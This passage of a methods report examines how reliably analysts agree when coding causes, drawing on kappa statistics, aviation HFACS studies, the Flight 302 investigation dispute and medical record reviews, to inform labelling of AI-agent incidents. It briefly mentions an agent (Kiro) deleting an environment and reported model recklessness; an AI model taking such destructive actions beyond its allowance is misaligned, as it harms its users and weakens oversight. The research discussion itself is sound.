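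The second paradox is that κ can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they use a category. For example, two pairs of raters each agree on 60 of 100 cases. In the first pair, one rater puts 60 cases in the first category and the other puts 70, which gives a κ of 0.13. In the second pair, those counts are 60 and 30, and κ is 0.26. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that this is a general feature of the formula.

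*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports only percent agreement, not κ, for its labels on coding-agent sessions, and cites Feinstein and Cicchetti as the reason. Its two human raters agreed on 78% of labels overall and 65% of causes. They also agreed 92% of the time on whether an episode had been resolved, but only about 9% of episodes had a visible resolution. Two raters who each marked a random 9% of episodes as resolved would agree 83% of the time, so much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance.

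Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that any reasonable measure has to depend on how common the categories are. If two raters each label 90% of cases positive, they must agree on at least 80% of them. An agreement rate of 80% is then the worst possible result, although it would be respectable if the categories were evenly split. This answers the first paradox well, but is less helpful with the second. If one analyst finds twice as much misalignment as another, they are probably using different definitions, and readers should not have to rely on κ alone to detect this. Publishing each analyst's totals would make the difference obvious.

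De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue that κ is often used for the wrong question, because it measures how well raters can tell cases apart in a particular sample, while a doctor usually wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis. The paper recommends calculating agreement separately for each answer, as Cicchetti and Feinstein had also proposed. For a yes-or-no label, agreement on "yes" is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of cases in which both raters said yes, and b and c are the numbers in which only the first or only the second did.

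The relabelling by Wang and colleagues shows why it is worth calculating agreement separately for each label. Their figures for attackers, 92% agreement and a κ of 0.68, fit only one table of counts: both sets of labels recorded an attacker in 8 incidents, only the original labels did in 2, only the new ones did in 4, and neither did in 58. Agreement was therefore 95% on "no attacker" but 73% on "attacker". The 73% is the relevant figure for anyone using the catalogue to study attacks, and neither the 92% nor the κ shows it on its own.

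The best-known proposed replacement for κ is probably Gwet's AC1, which has a similar formula but gives a lower estimate of chance agreement when one category dominates. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 can be high even when the raters' labels are unrelated. In their example of two raters who each label 90% of cases positive and agree as little as possible, AC1 is 0.76 and κ is −0.11. On the attacker labels above, AC1 would be 0.89 for the model and 0.84 for the labeller who wrote "no attacker" every time, so it would barely distinguish between them.

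Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another alternative, the B-statistic, because it stays closer to percent agreement when the categories are unbalanced. But in one of their scenarios, two raters each use the rare category for five of 100 cases, and never for the same case. The B-statistic is about 0.90 and κ is −0.05. If the rare category were misalignment, the two analysts would not have agreed on a single example of it, and κ would show this more clearly. Publishing the full table would be better still, since readers could then calculate whichever measure they need.

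### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe a κ between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial". The word comes from Landis and Koch, who needed labels to discuss their multiple sclerosis example and called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints their scale beside another, in which the same range is "good" and values up to 0.20 are "poor" instead of "slight".

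These words are more precise than the data usually justify. The interval for the attacker label runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". In the invented example, merging two categories raised the analysts' agreement from "moderate" to "substantial", although neither of them changed a label. How much agreement is enough depends on the use. A κ of 0.54 might be enough for deciding which incidents to read first, but it would be alarmingly low if one analyst's label decided whether a company had broken the law.

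### What labelling errors do to counts

Even fairly accurate coders can produce badly wrong statistics about a rare cause. Suppose that misalignment causes 10% of incidents, and that coders recognise 80% of those cases (their sensitivity) and withhold the label from 90% of the others (their specificity).

Out of 1,000 incidents, 100 are misalignment, and the coders label 80 of them correctly. They also label 90 of the other 900 as misalignment. The catalogue therefore lists 170 incidents (17%) as misalignment, which overstates the true number by 70%, and only 80 of those 170 labels (47%) are correct.

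Coding errors also distort trends. If true misalignment doubled to 20% of incidents, the labelled share would rise only from 17% to 24%. If there were no misalignment at all, the coders would still report 10%. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total by subtracting the 10% false-positive rate from the 17% and dividing by 0.70 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This recovers the true 10%, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Estimating the error rates also requires some incidents whose true cause is known, which an agreement study can't provide.

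### Study designs that inflate agreement

All these calculations assume that the analysts work independently. If the second analyst can see the first's label, the study partly measures deference, because when a case could reasonably go either way, it is easier to accept a colleague's answer than to defend another one. Wang and colleagues report that an author read a sample of 30 incidents and agreed with every final label. Even complete agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than if the same author had chosen the same labels without seeing them first.

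Raters who wrote the codebook are also likely to agree more often than raters who didn't. They remember how they settled borderline cases, and some of those decisions never reach the written definitions. A codebook meant for others therefore needs to be tested on people who did not help write it. Two researchers developed Tang and colleagues' categories over three rounds of revision, and two researchers then labelled the test sample. If these were the same people, their 65% agreement on causes may be higher than two newcomers with only the codebook would reach.

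AI raters may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Two models can learn from much of the same public text, and a misleading prompt may cause both to err. Wang and colleagues took their first two labellers from different companies, which probably helps, but gave both the same prompt. The model that later relabelled 72 incidents had already settled 134 disagreements between those two across the catalogue. For any of the 72 that were among those 134, comparing its new label with the final one partly measures the model's consistency with its own earlier decision.

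Shared errors can raise agreement between coders while making the labels they agree on less accurate. If two coders with the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity from the earlier example make independent errors, they agree on about 81% of incidents and κ is only 0.31, but when both write "misalignment" they are right 88% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every incident and κ is 1, but their "misalignment" labels are right only 47% of the time.

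## How well do aviation analysts agree on the causes of accidents?

Aviation analysts often use a codebook to classify the human causes of accidents. The most widely used is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell based on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model, an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. HFACS sorts the holes into 19 categories in four tiers, from the person at the controls to the top of the organisation.

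| Tier | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations, exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment, technological environment, adverse mental state, adverse physiological state, physical or mental limitations, communication and planning, fitness for duty |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations |
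| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, organisational process |

In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) distinguishes four types of unsafe acts. Skill-based errors are slips of attention or memory in routine tasks, such as skipping a step in a checklist. In a decision error, someone carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. Perceptual errors happen when someone misinterprets poor sensory information. Violations are deliberate breaches of the rules, called routine if people in authority tolerate them and exceptional if they don't.

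Violations differ from errors in intent, as misuse differs from mistakes. But a pilot who flies an airliner without the mandatory co-pilot intends only to break the rule and presumably hopes to land safely, so a violation is closer to the recklessness that Anthropic found in its models than to misuse.

HFACS has no category for an unsafe act by a machine. It classifies badly designed automation under "technological environment", as a condition that made a person's unsafe act more likely.

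### Sorting factors that someone else has found

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops. The researchers took 95 causal factors from real accident reports, five for each HFACS category, and each participant sorted all of them twice, two weeks apart. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and judged HFACS reliable. Participants agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers than with one another.

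Ergai's dissertation, which describes the same design, reports acceptable agreement on the four tiers and lower agreement on the 19 categories. Five categories fell below the minimum standard: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation. The same five failed when Ergai compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. This suggests a problem with the definitions or the descriptions of the factors, since people with settled but different readings of a category would have given the same answers both times.

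Skill-based errors and decision errors, two of the categories with weak agreement, are also among the most common. In most of the industries that Ergai reviewed, skill-based errors were the most frequent unsafe act, and decision errors often came second. The test included five factors per category, so these two made up only 10 of its 95 factors. They would make up a larger share of the factors in an ordinary accident file, so analysts would probably agree less on those files than they did in the test.

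*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) found much lower agreement on incidents from military air traffic control. Air traffic controllers and human factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook, read 14 incident reports and coded the findings attached to them. Agreement on categories was low in both groups, so expertise in human factors made little difference. Olsen's participants were also sorting findings that someone else had written, so ready-made findings don't guarantee agreement. The weaker training may explain part of the gap. The choice of material may also have contributed, because Ergai and colleagues chose five examples of each category, and these may have been clearer than the findings in Olsen's 14 reports.

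### Finding the factors in a narrative

O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, tested how well analysts both identify the factors in an accident and classify them. The US military's version of HFACS adds 147 detailed codes below the categories. O'Connor had 123 naval aviators training as safety officers read about a real accident and record every code that applied. Fifty-eight read about an aeroplane accident and 65 about a helicopter accident. The exercise was graded coursework, so they had a reason to take care.

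The aviators agreed mainly on what had not contributed. At least half of them chose the same code only seven times for the aeroplane accident and ten times for the helicopter accident, and none of those 17 choices reached O'Connor's threshold for substantial agreement. Among the codes that most aviators rejected, 72% reached that threshold for the aeroplane and 88% for the helicopter. Many of these rejections were easy, because a rater can dismiss 35 codes immediately if weather, equipment and illness clearly played no part.

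The threshold was strict, because under O'Connor's formula a code passes only if about 89% of raters give the same answer. "Overconfidence" failed for the helicopter accident even though 86% of the aviators chose it. But the aviators also did badly on a comparison that doesn't use this threshold. Two human factors experts, who could themselves have been wrong, had agreed on a reference list of 21 codes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators chose only 6 of the 21 and 9 of the 26 significantly more often than chance. They chose another 8 and 9 significantly less often than chance, so most aviators left out each of those codes. Even the 6 may be too high, because two of those codes are missing from O'Connor's own list of the codes that most aviators chose.

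Some of the disagreement was harmless. The definition of "complacency" mentions an attitude of overconfidence, so two raters who saw the same flaw in a pilot could record different codes. The disagreement about violations looks more serious. The experts recorded a routine violation in both accidents, but only 14% of the aviators did so for the aeroplane and 48% for the helicopter. More of them, 81%, agreed with the experts that the helicopter accident involved a violation through lack of discipline. To recognise a routine violation, a rater needs to know what superiors were willing to tolerate, which may not be clear from a short summary.

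In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010), O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 officers code information from an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. The mean kappa was an acceptable 0.75, but on average at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the selected codes.

When analysts choose from a long list of codes, a high percentage of agreement can hide disagreement about the causes. Suppose two analysts each choose ten of the 147 codes and have five in common. They agree on 137 codes, or 93%, but 132 of those are codes that neither chose. Half of the causes on each analyst's list are missing from the other's.

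### The argument over fourteen papers

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Wiegmann and Shappell had created the system.

Burnham (2017), a safety professional at the US Air Force Safety Center, objected to the review in a letter to the journal. By Burnham's count, eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability, and five of the other six found the system unreliable. The only favourable one used two raters. Burnham also complained that the review listed three studies of the military version as "reliable" based on their overall figures, although O'Connor and his co-authors had attributed those figures to the easy rejections.

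In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell did not dispute the count. He argued that the 147 codes are a military addition and that HFACS should not be judged by them. He also cited the 125-person study, which answers the complaint about small numbers of raters. He listed methodological problems that could explain poor results, including making coders identify causal factors before classifying them.

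This is a reasonable defence of HFACS as a way to classify causes that investigators have already written down, which is how analysts mostly use it. But it is a poor reason to set those studies aside when the question is whether independent analysts would reach the same explanation, because they have to identify the factors as well as classify them. Suppose that two analysts each have a 70% chance of noticing a certain factor, independently of each other, and that when both notice it they classify it the same way 80% of the time. Both will record it under the same category only 39% of the time, whereas their agreement would be 80% in a study that gave them the factor.

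### What training and shorter lists achieved

Cohen and colleagues found that reliability was higher in studies that gave raters more training and in those that stayed close to the original framework. O'Connor's aviators had two hours of practice with the military version, whereas earlier studies gave raters 10 to 16 hours to reach acceptable agreement. But those studies mostly compared pairs of specially trained raters, so the extra hours may not account for the whole difference.

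The effect of training can also fade. In *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2018), Cotter and Yesilbas trained three instructor pilots, checked their agreement, and had them classify 347 reports on serious US Air Force accidents. Agreement between the pilots was 72% at the end of training but 53% in a random sample of the later work. Each pilot's agreement with his or her own ratings hardly fell, from 85–93% to 79–93%. The later cases may have been harder, or each pilot may have gradually settled on a personal way of handling borderline cases, which a check on individual consistency would not detect.

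The evidence that shorter lists improve agreement comes mostly from comparing levels of detail. Ergai's raters agreed more on tiers than on categories, and O'Connor's had trouble with the 147 far more detailed military codes. O'Connor recommended cutting those codes by at least a third. That would probably help where definitions overlap, but not where a rater missed the factor altogether.

Shorter lists also give less detail. The military added its codes because critics had found the original categories too coarse to identify specific problems or suggest remedies. According to Burnham, the Air Force stopped coding some of its less serious accidents in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable.

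### Three investigating bodies and one crash

A coder who works from a finished report relies on the investigators' judgments about the cause, which other investigators might not share. After the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, for example, official investigators with access to the same flight recordings disagreed about what caused it.

The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) led the inquiry. Its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes how a sensor on the left side, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, began to give false readings just after take-off. The left sensor's reading reached 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never exceeded about 15. The false readings triggered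 MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when that angle appears too steep. MCAS issued four nose-down commands, and the pilots pulled back on the controls with a force of up to 110 pounds.

The Ethiopian investigators named a single probable cause of the crash, which Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes. They concluded that false sensor data made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

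French investigators had read out the recorders for Ethiopia, and they accepted the analysis of MCAS. Their objection was that the crew was missing from the causes. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists five contributing factors that the French bureau wanted to add:

- Before MCAS first activated, the crew did not carry out the procedures for an approaching stall and for unreliable airspeed.
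- The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, contrary to the stall procedure.
- The crew made too little use of the electric trim, which adjusts the tail and would have relieved the force on the controls.
- The captain did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive.
- The airline sent pilots information about MCAS through a document system that could not show whether they had read and understood it.

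American investigators also wanted the crew's handling of the emergency listed among the causes. They disputed the conclusion that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable.

The disagreement is clearest over why the crew had trouble trimming the aircraft by hand. After the second MCAS activation, they switched off the electric trim, which also stopped MCAS from moving the tail. About a minute later, the first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. This fits the Ethiopian finding that MCAS had put the aircraft into an unrecoverable state. But BEA argued that the forces on the hand wheel had become unmanageable because the aircraft was flying too fast and the crew had trimmed too little. The two explanations are compatible, because the crew would not have needed the wheel without MCAS and might have been able to turn it at a lower speed.

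Much of the evidence for the French additions is in the Ethiopian report. EAIB's transcript of the cockpit recording includes the captain's calls for the autopilot and an overspeed warning that lasted until the end of the flight. The two bureaus therefore disagreed less about what the pilots did than about whether to count it as a cause. On that question the French case seems stronger, because listing the crew's actions doesn't excuse the design of MCAS. It is harder to say how well a crew should have performed with a stall warning shaking the controls. Crews in a simulator, whose lives weren't at risk, felt it was instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed.

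The French analysis also relies partly on inference about what the pilots noticed. The flight data recorder did not store two warnings about conflicting instruments, so investigators used calculations and simulation to establish that the displays had shown them. BEA concluded that the crew most probably never saw the warnings, because neither pilot mentioned them. This is plausible, but a busy pilot can notice a warning without mentioning it.

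Each side had a connection that could make an outsider suspicious. Ethiopian Airlines was a technical adviser to the Ethiopian bureau, and Boeing advised the American investigators. The French bureau is harder to suspect, since Ethiopia had brought it in to help with the damaged recorders. Its agreement with the Americans somewhat supports their view, although both had taken part in the same consultations on the draft.

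International rules require the country leading an investigation to amend its draft in response to such comments, or to append them if it disagrees and the other country asks. The Ethiopian bureau did not append them. According to BEA, the report linked to a different French document from the one BEA had asked the Ethiopian bureau to attach. The US National Transportation Safety Board took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself (NTSB, 2022).

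John Lauber, a former member of the American board, argued in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that ignoring the other factors means missing important safety lessons. A database built from the Ethiopian report alone would miss them too. Two HFACS coders could classify the report's contributing factors identically and never record the crew's missed procedures, because the report didn't list them as causes.

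### What carries over to AI agents

The disputes over Flight 302 and Amazon's outage were both about whether to list a known contributing factor as a cause. Amazon blamed a person and not its software, while the Ethiopian bureau blamed software and left out the crew. Better definitions of the categories would not have settled either dispute, because a category is only useful once an analyst has decided to list the factor.

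The studies also suggest how to test a codebook for AI incidents. Raters should find the factors themselves from the logs or the original reports. Researchers should then publish the raters' agreement on the causes they chose separately from their agreement on the causes they rejected, and should measure agreement again after the raters have been working for some time.

Borrowing the HFACS categories would be a mistake. Some, such as fatigue and illness, apply only to human bodies, and raters would easily agree to reject them for an agent, which would make agreement look better than it was. O'Connor describes a similar mismatch in navy diving, where an analysis of 263 accidents never used the navy's subcategory for "crew resource management". Skill-based and decision errors would also be hard to tell apart in agents, even though OpenClaw's loss of an instruction looks like a lapse of memory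 and Kiro's deletion of an environment looks like a bad decision. People trained in HFACS could not apply those two categories reliably even to other people, and nobody knows whether a language model has anything like the routine, barely conscious actions that define a skill-based error.

The largest difference is that MCAS followed a fixed rule and responded to a false reading as its designers had programmed it to. Investigators could blame the design or the crew, but they had no reason to ask whether the software had noticed the danger and carried on. With an AI agent, the answer to that question can decide between operator error and misalignment. The aviation studies never tested it, so we can't infer from their agreement figures how well analysts would answer it. The closest comparison is the distinction between an error and a routine violation, on which O'Connor's aviators often differed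 from the experts even though they were judging other pilots.

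## How well do clinicians agree on whether treatment or error caused harm?

Doctors and pharmacists who investigate a past harm face much the same problem as crash investigators, but they can test the cause of some harms. If a patient develops a rash on a new drug, the doctor can stop the drug and see whether the rash goes away. Reviewers judging whether better care would have prevented a death can rely only on the record.

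### Did the drug cause the reaction?

A patient who takes an antibiotic for an infection and develops a rash may be reacting to the drug, the infection or something else. Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, names the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale as the most widely used methods for deciding whether a drug caused a reaction.

The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala, gives experts written criteria for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. A reaction is "certain" if the timing fits, no illness or other drug can explain it, it is medically specific, it subsides when the patient stops the drug and, if a doctor needs more proof, it returns when the patient takes the drug again. It is "probable" if another explanation is unlikely and the patient improved after stopping, and "possible" if the timing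 fits but an illness or another drug could also explain it. "Unlikely" means the timing is wrong and other explanations are plausible. The other two categories cover reports that await more data and those too incomplete or contradictory to assess.

The Naranjo scale, from 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten questions and adds up the points. An answer of "unknown" scores zero. The last column shows the scores for an invented patient who got a rash three days after starting an antibiotic. A doctor saw and photographed the rash, which faded when the patient stopped taking the drug.

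| Question | Yes | No | Rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | −1 or +2 |
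| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find the drug at toxic concentrations? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

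A rater who thinks a virus could have caused the rash gives the case 4 points, which is "possible". A rater who rules out a virus gives it 7, and one who answers "unknown" gives it 5, both of which are "probable". The scale narrows the disagreement to whether a virus could have caused the rash, but doesn't resolve it. The same raters would also disagree on this question if they used the WHO-UMC criteria.

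In *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues (2007) asked five senior experts to judge 31 pairs of a drug and an event on seven separate criteria, and to estimate the overall probability that the drug was responsible. Rating each criterion separately makes it possible to see where the experts disagreed.

### Why stopping and restarting a drug is better evidence

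A medical record can show that a patient developed a rash after taking a drug, but not whether the rash would have appeared without the drug. If the rash fades after the patient stops taking the drug, that is only weak evidence that the drug caused it, because most rashes fade anyway.

Restarting the drug is a much better test, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. Suppose a doctor thinks the drug and the virus are equally likely causes. Suppose also that a drug rash would return on re-exposure 80% of the time, and that a viral rash would return by coincidence then 5% of the time. If the rash returns, the probability that the drug caused it rises from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. If it doesn't return, the probability falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or 17%.

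On the Naranjo scale, a returning rash adds two points, which raises the scores of the raters above from 4 and 7 to 6 and 9. They still disagree, now between "probable" and "definite", partly because the scale scores each question separately. If the rash came back after the virus had cleared, the first rater ought to reconsider the answer about other causes, but the scale includes no step for doing so.

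Doctors often can't run this test. Some patients have died, and giving a patient a drug again after it nearly killed them would be indefensible. The test can also mislead, because a patient who expects to feel sick may feel sick on any tablet, which is why the scale includes a question about placebos. Rerunning an AI agent's session carries no such danger to a patient, though it raises other problems.

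In practice, much of the information needed to answer the Naranjo scale's questions is missing. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, looked at 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. Two raters will agree on those questions almost automatically, because the record they share lacks the information.

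### Do the scales help?

In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, the paper that introduced the Naranjo scale, two physicians and four pharmacists first worked without the scale, independently classifying 63 suspected reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Their agreement ranged from 38% to 63%, and κ from 0.21 to 0.40. When they rated the same cases with the scale six and 22 weeks later, they agreed far more often.

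That was encouraging, but the raters were the scale's first users and had seen the cases before. Later results are mixed. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, which presents a rival tool, seven investigators rated 37 published case reports and reached a κ of 0.43. One pair agreed on 97% of the cases and another on 57%, so the result of a study with only two raters could depend heavily on which two it used. The investigators gave the top rating, "definite", in 21% of their assessments, while the doctors who wrote the reports, whose journal required the Naranjo scale, had given it to 8% of the cases.

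Scoring methods and experts don't agree very well with each other either. Macedo, Marques and colleagues (2005), in *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, compared published scoring methods with an expert panel on 200 reported reactions. The average κ was 0.26, and the scoring methods did worse when a reaction had other possible causes. The comparison doesn't show which was right, because the panel had no way to check its answers.

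High agreement can also come mostly from the easy cases, as it did among O'Connor's naval aviators. *Hospitalizations Due to Adverse Drug Events in the Elderly* compares a research team's judgement with a modified Naranjo scale on 290 hospital admissions. The team rated 223 admissions "doubtful" and the scale rated 226 "doubtful", with 217 in common. Of the 58 admissions that neither method rated "doubtful", only six were "probable" on both.

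The best recent figures come from groups that practised together. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026), three experts used the WHO-UMC criteria to build an answer key for testing language models. In a pilot on five cases, they missed their target, which included a κ of at least 0.50. They then discussed how to read the criteria and tried five new cases, on which κ was 0.64. In the main study, κ was 0.76 over 337 assessments. Three other experts followed nearly the same procedure for *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (2026). They also failed their first pilot and ended with a κ of 0.75.

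A short discussion seems to improve agreement considerably, but it isn't clear why. The experts may have come to understand the criteria better, or they may have settled on conventions that another group would have chosen differently. Each κ measures agreement within only one trio, so testing whether the two trios share the same conventions would require giving both the same cases.

### Did the care cause the injury, and was it anyone's fault?

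In studies of hospital care, reviewers usually judge first whether medical care, rather than the illness, injured the patient. Such an injury is called an "adverse event". They then judge whether it was preventable or whether it resulted from negligence, meaning care below the expected standard. A preventable injury isn't always due to negligence, because staff can meet the standard at the time and still see afterwards how they might have avoided the injury.

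Studies usually have clinicians read the records. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* describes the Utah and Colorado study, in which nurses screened 15,000 hospital stays from 1992 for 18 warning signs. If a record had at least one sign, a trained physician read it and decided whether there had been an adverse event and whether it was negligent.

Physicians can disagree widely even about whether care caused an injury. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) analyses 7,533 records from New York hospitals, each read independently by two physicians. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases, and they disagreed completely in 971. Even after adjustment for the records each physician received, some found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in about 10% of their records and others in about 44%.

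Clinicians agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. An infected wound appears in the record, but to identify a missed diagnosis, reviewers have to judge what a competent doctor would have noticed. Much operator error with AI agents requires the same kind of judgment. For example, nobody required a second approval before Kiro could delete an environment, and an analyst has to decide whether somebody should have required one.

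Reviewers tend to agree even less about preventability. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital's review committee reassessed the records of 50 patients who had died, without seeing its earlier verdicts. Agreement between the two reviews (κ) was 0.64 on whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.32 on whether it was preventable. Of the 17 events the committee first called potentially preventable, it called seven not preventable the second time.

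One specialist read the record for each case and presented it to the committee. When a different specialist presented the case the second time, κ for preventability fell to 0.03, but with so few cases the interval runs up to 0.55. Klein and colleagues also report a κ of 0.64 and 57% agreement where the same specialist presented both times. κ cannot exceed percent agreement, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

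The Dutch result for preventability is fairly typical. In *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies, nine of which reported how reliably a single reviewer could judge whether a death was preventable. The median reliability was 0.33. For preventable adverse events, reliability ranged from 0.21 to 0.76, with a Canadian study at 0.69. The review found no data on how the choice or training of reviewers affected reliability.

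### When disagreement changes the count

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Part of the evidence came from record reviews, and two groups then tested how much such estimates depended on the reviewers.

Thomas and colleagues (2002) had physicians review each of 500 Utah and Colorado records three times, independently. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' 2019 review lists the resulting agreement on preventability as κ = 0.19 to 0.23. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, the researchers counted fewer errors when they required three reviewers, all highly confident, instead of one. Depending on the rule, the same records could yield an estimated national death toll from 50% below the Institute's figure to 30% above it.

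Hayward and Hofer (2001) studied 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". Both figures were similar to those in earlier studies.

Hofer later joined a team that reanalysed these deaths along with 191 from England and Wales. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* that real differences between the cases explained only 23% of the variation in the American reviews and 27% in the British ones, and that the rest was noise. After they removed this noise statistically, a typical reviewer would judge fewer than 1% of the deaths probably or definitely preventable.

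The count falls because noise inflates the number of extreme judgements. In the British data, the middle half of the raw estimates of the chance of preventing the death ranged from 3% to 28%. Removing the noise narrowed that range to between 7% and 18% and hardly changed the median. A death counts as preventable only if the estimate is above 50%, and when almost all the true values are well below that threshold, errors push many more cases above it than below it. A rare cause such as misalignment would be overcounted for the same reason, as in the earlier example where 10% of incidents became 17% of labels.

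Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculated that even a majority vote of three reviewers can overestimate preventable deaths by 50 to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as 50 reviewers per case. A statistical correction can get close to the right total with fewer reviewers, provided that some cases have enough reviews to show how much reviewers disagree. The veterans study had somewhat few repeat reviews for this, since 49 of its 111 deaths had only one review.

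Studies can report similar rates even when their reviewers disagree about which deaths to count. A critic of Hayward and Hofer, writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001), pointed out that their 6% was close to the 8% in the earlier Harvard Medical Practice Study, and that two studies rarely agree so well. Reviewers in the Harvard study agreed only weakly about negligence (κ = 0.24). If noise inflated both rates by a similar amount, they would match and both be too high.

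These reliability figures are low partly because the cases are so alike. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, physicians gave 1,920 ratings of how preventable a death was, from 0 to 100, and 80% of the ratings were exactly zero. The reliability of a single reviewer was only 0.14, even though reviewers agreed most of the time that nothing would have saved the patient. The same effect lowers κ when one category dominates. Reviewers therefore seem less erratic than the 0.14 suggests, but the few deaths on which they differ are the ones a hospital wants to find.

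### What extra reviewers can and cannot fix

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging makes them partly cancel out. When a single review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.25, twelve reviews give a combined reliability of 3 / 3.75, or 0.80. At the more typical 0.35, it takes eight reviews to reach 0.8 and 17 to reach 0.9, which testing specialists often recommend when the stakes are high. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues note in their 2019 review that hospitals and courts commonly use far fewer reviews.

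Some remedies take less work but may not help much. One is to correct for reviewers who are generally strict or lenient. In the 2016 study, such differences made up only about a fifth of the noise. Most of the noise was specific to one reviewer's reading of one case, which this correction does not reduce.

Another approach is to let reviewers discuss the cases. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which discussion raised κ only from 0.36 to 0.40. The drug experts' agreement improved a great deal after discussion, probably because the WHO-UMC system gave them definite criteria and they settled how to read these before judging new cases. Klein and colleagues attribute their own poor result to the lack of a clear definition of "preventable".

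Adding reviewers doesn't remove an error that they all share. Suppose that better care would have given a patient a 10% chance of survival, but knowing that the patient died raises every reviewer's estimate by 15 points. If the reviewers' individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging 16 estimates reduces it to 5 points, but the average still centres on 25%. The reliability figure doesn't reflect this shared error, because adding 15 points to every case doesn't change the differences between cases.

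None of the 23 studies in the 2019 review hid the outcome from reviewers, and doctors tend to judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. The APSF critic suspected the opposite bias. Estimates of deaths from error had become notorious by 2001, and the critic thought many physicians, including some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers, wanted to show that the problem wasn't so bad. Every reviewer on a panel could share either bias.

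A shared source can mislead analysts of AI incidents just as a shared attitude can, and *Aftonbladet*'s story about the deleted reality show would have done so.

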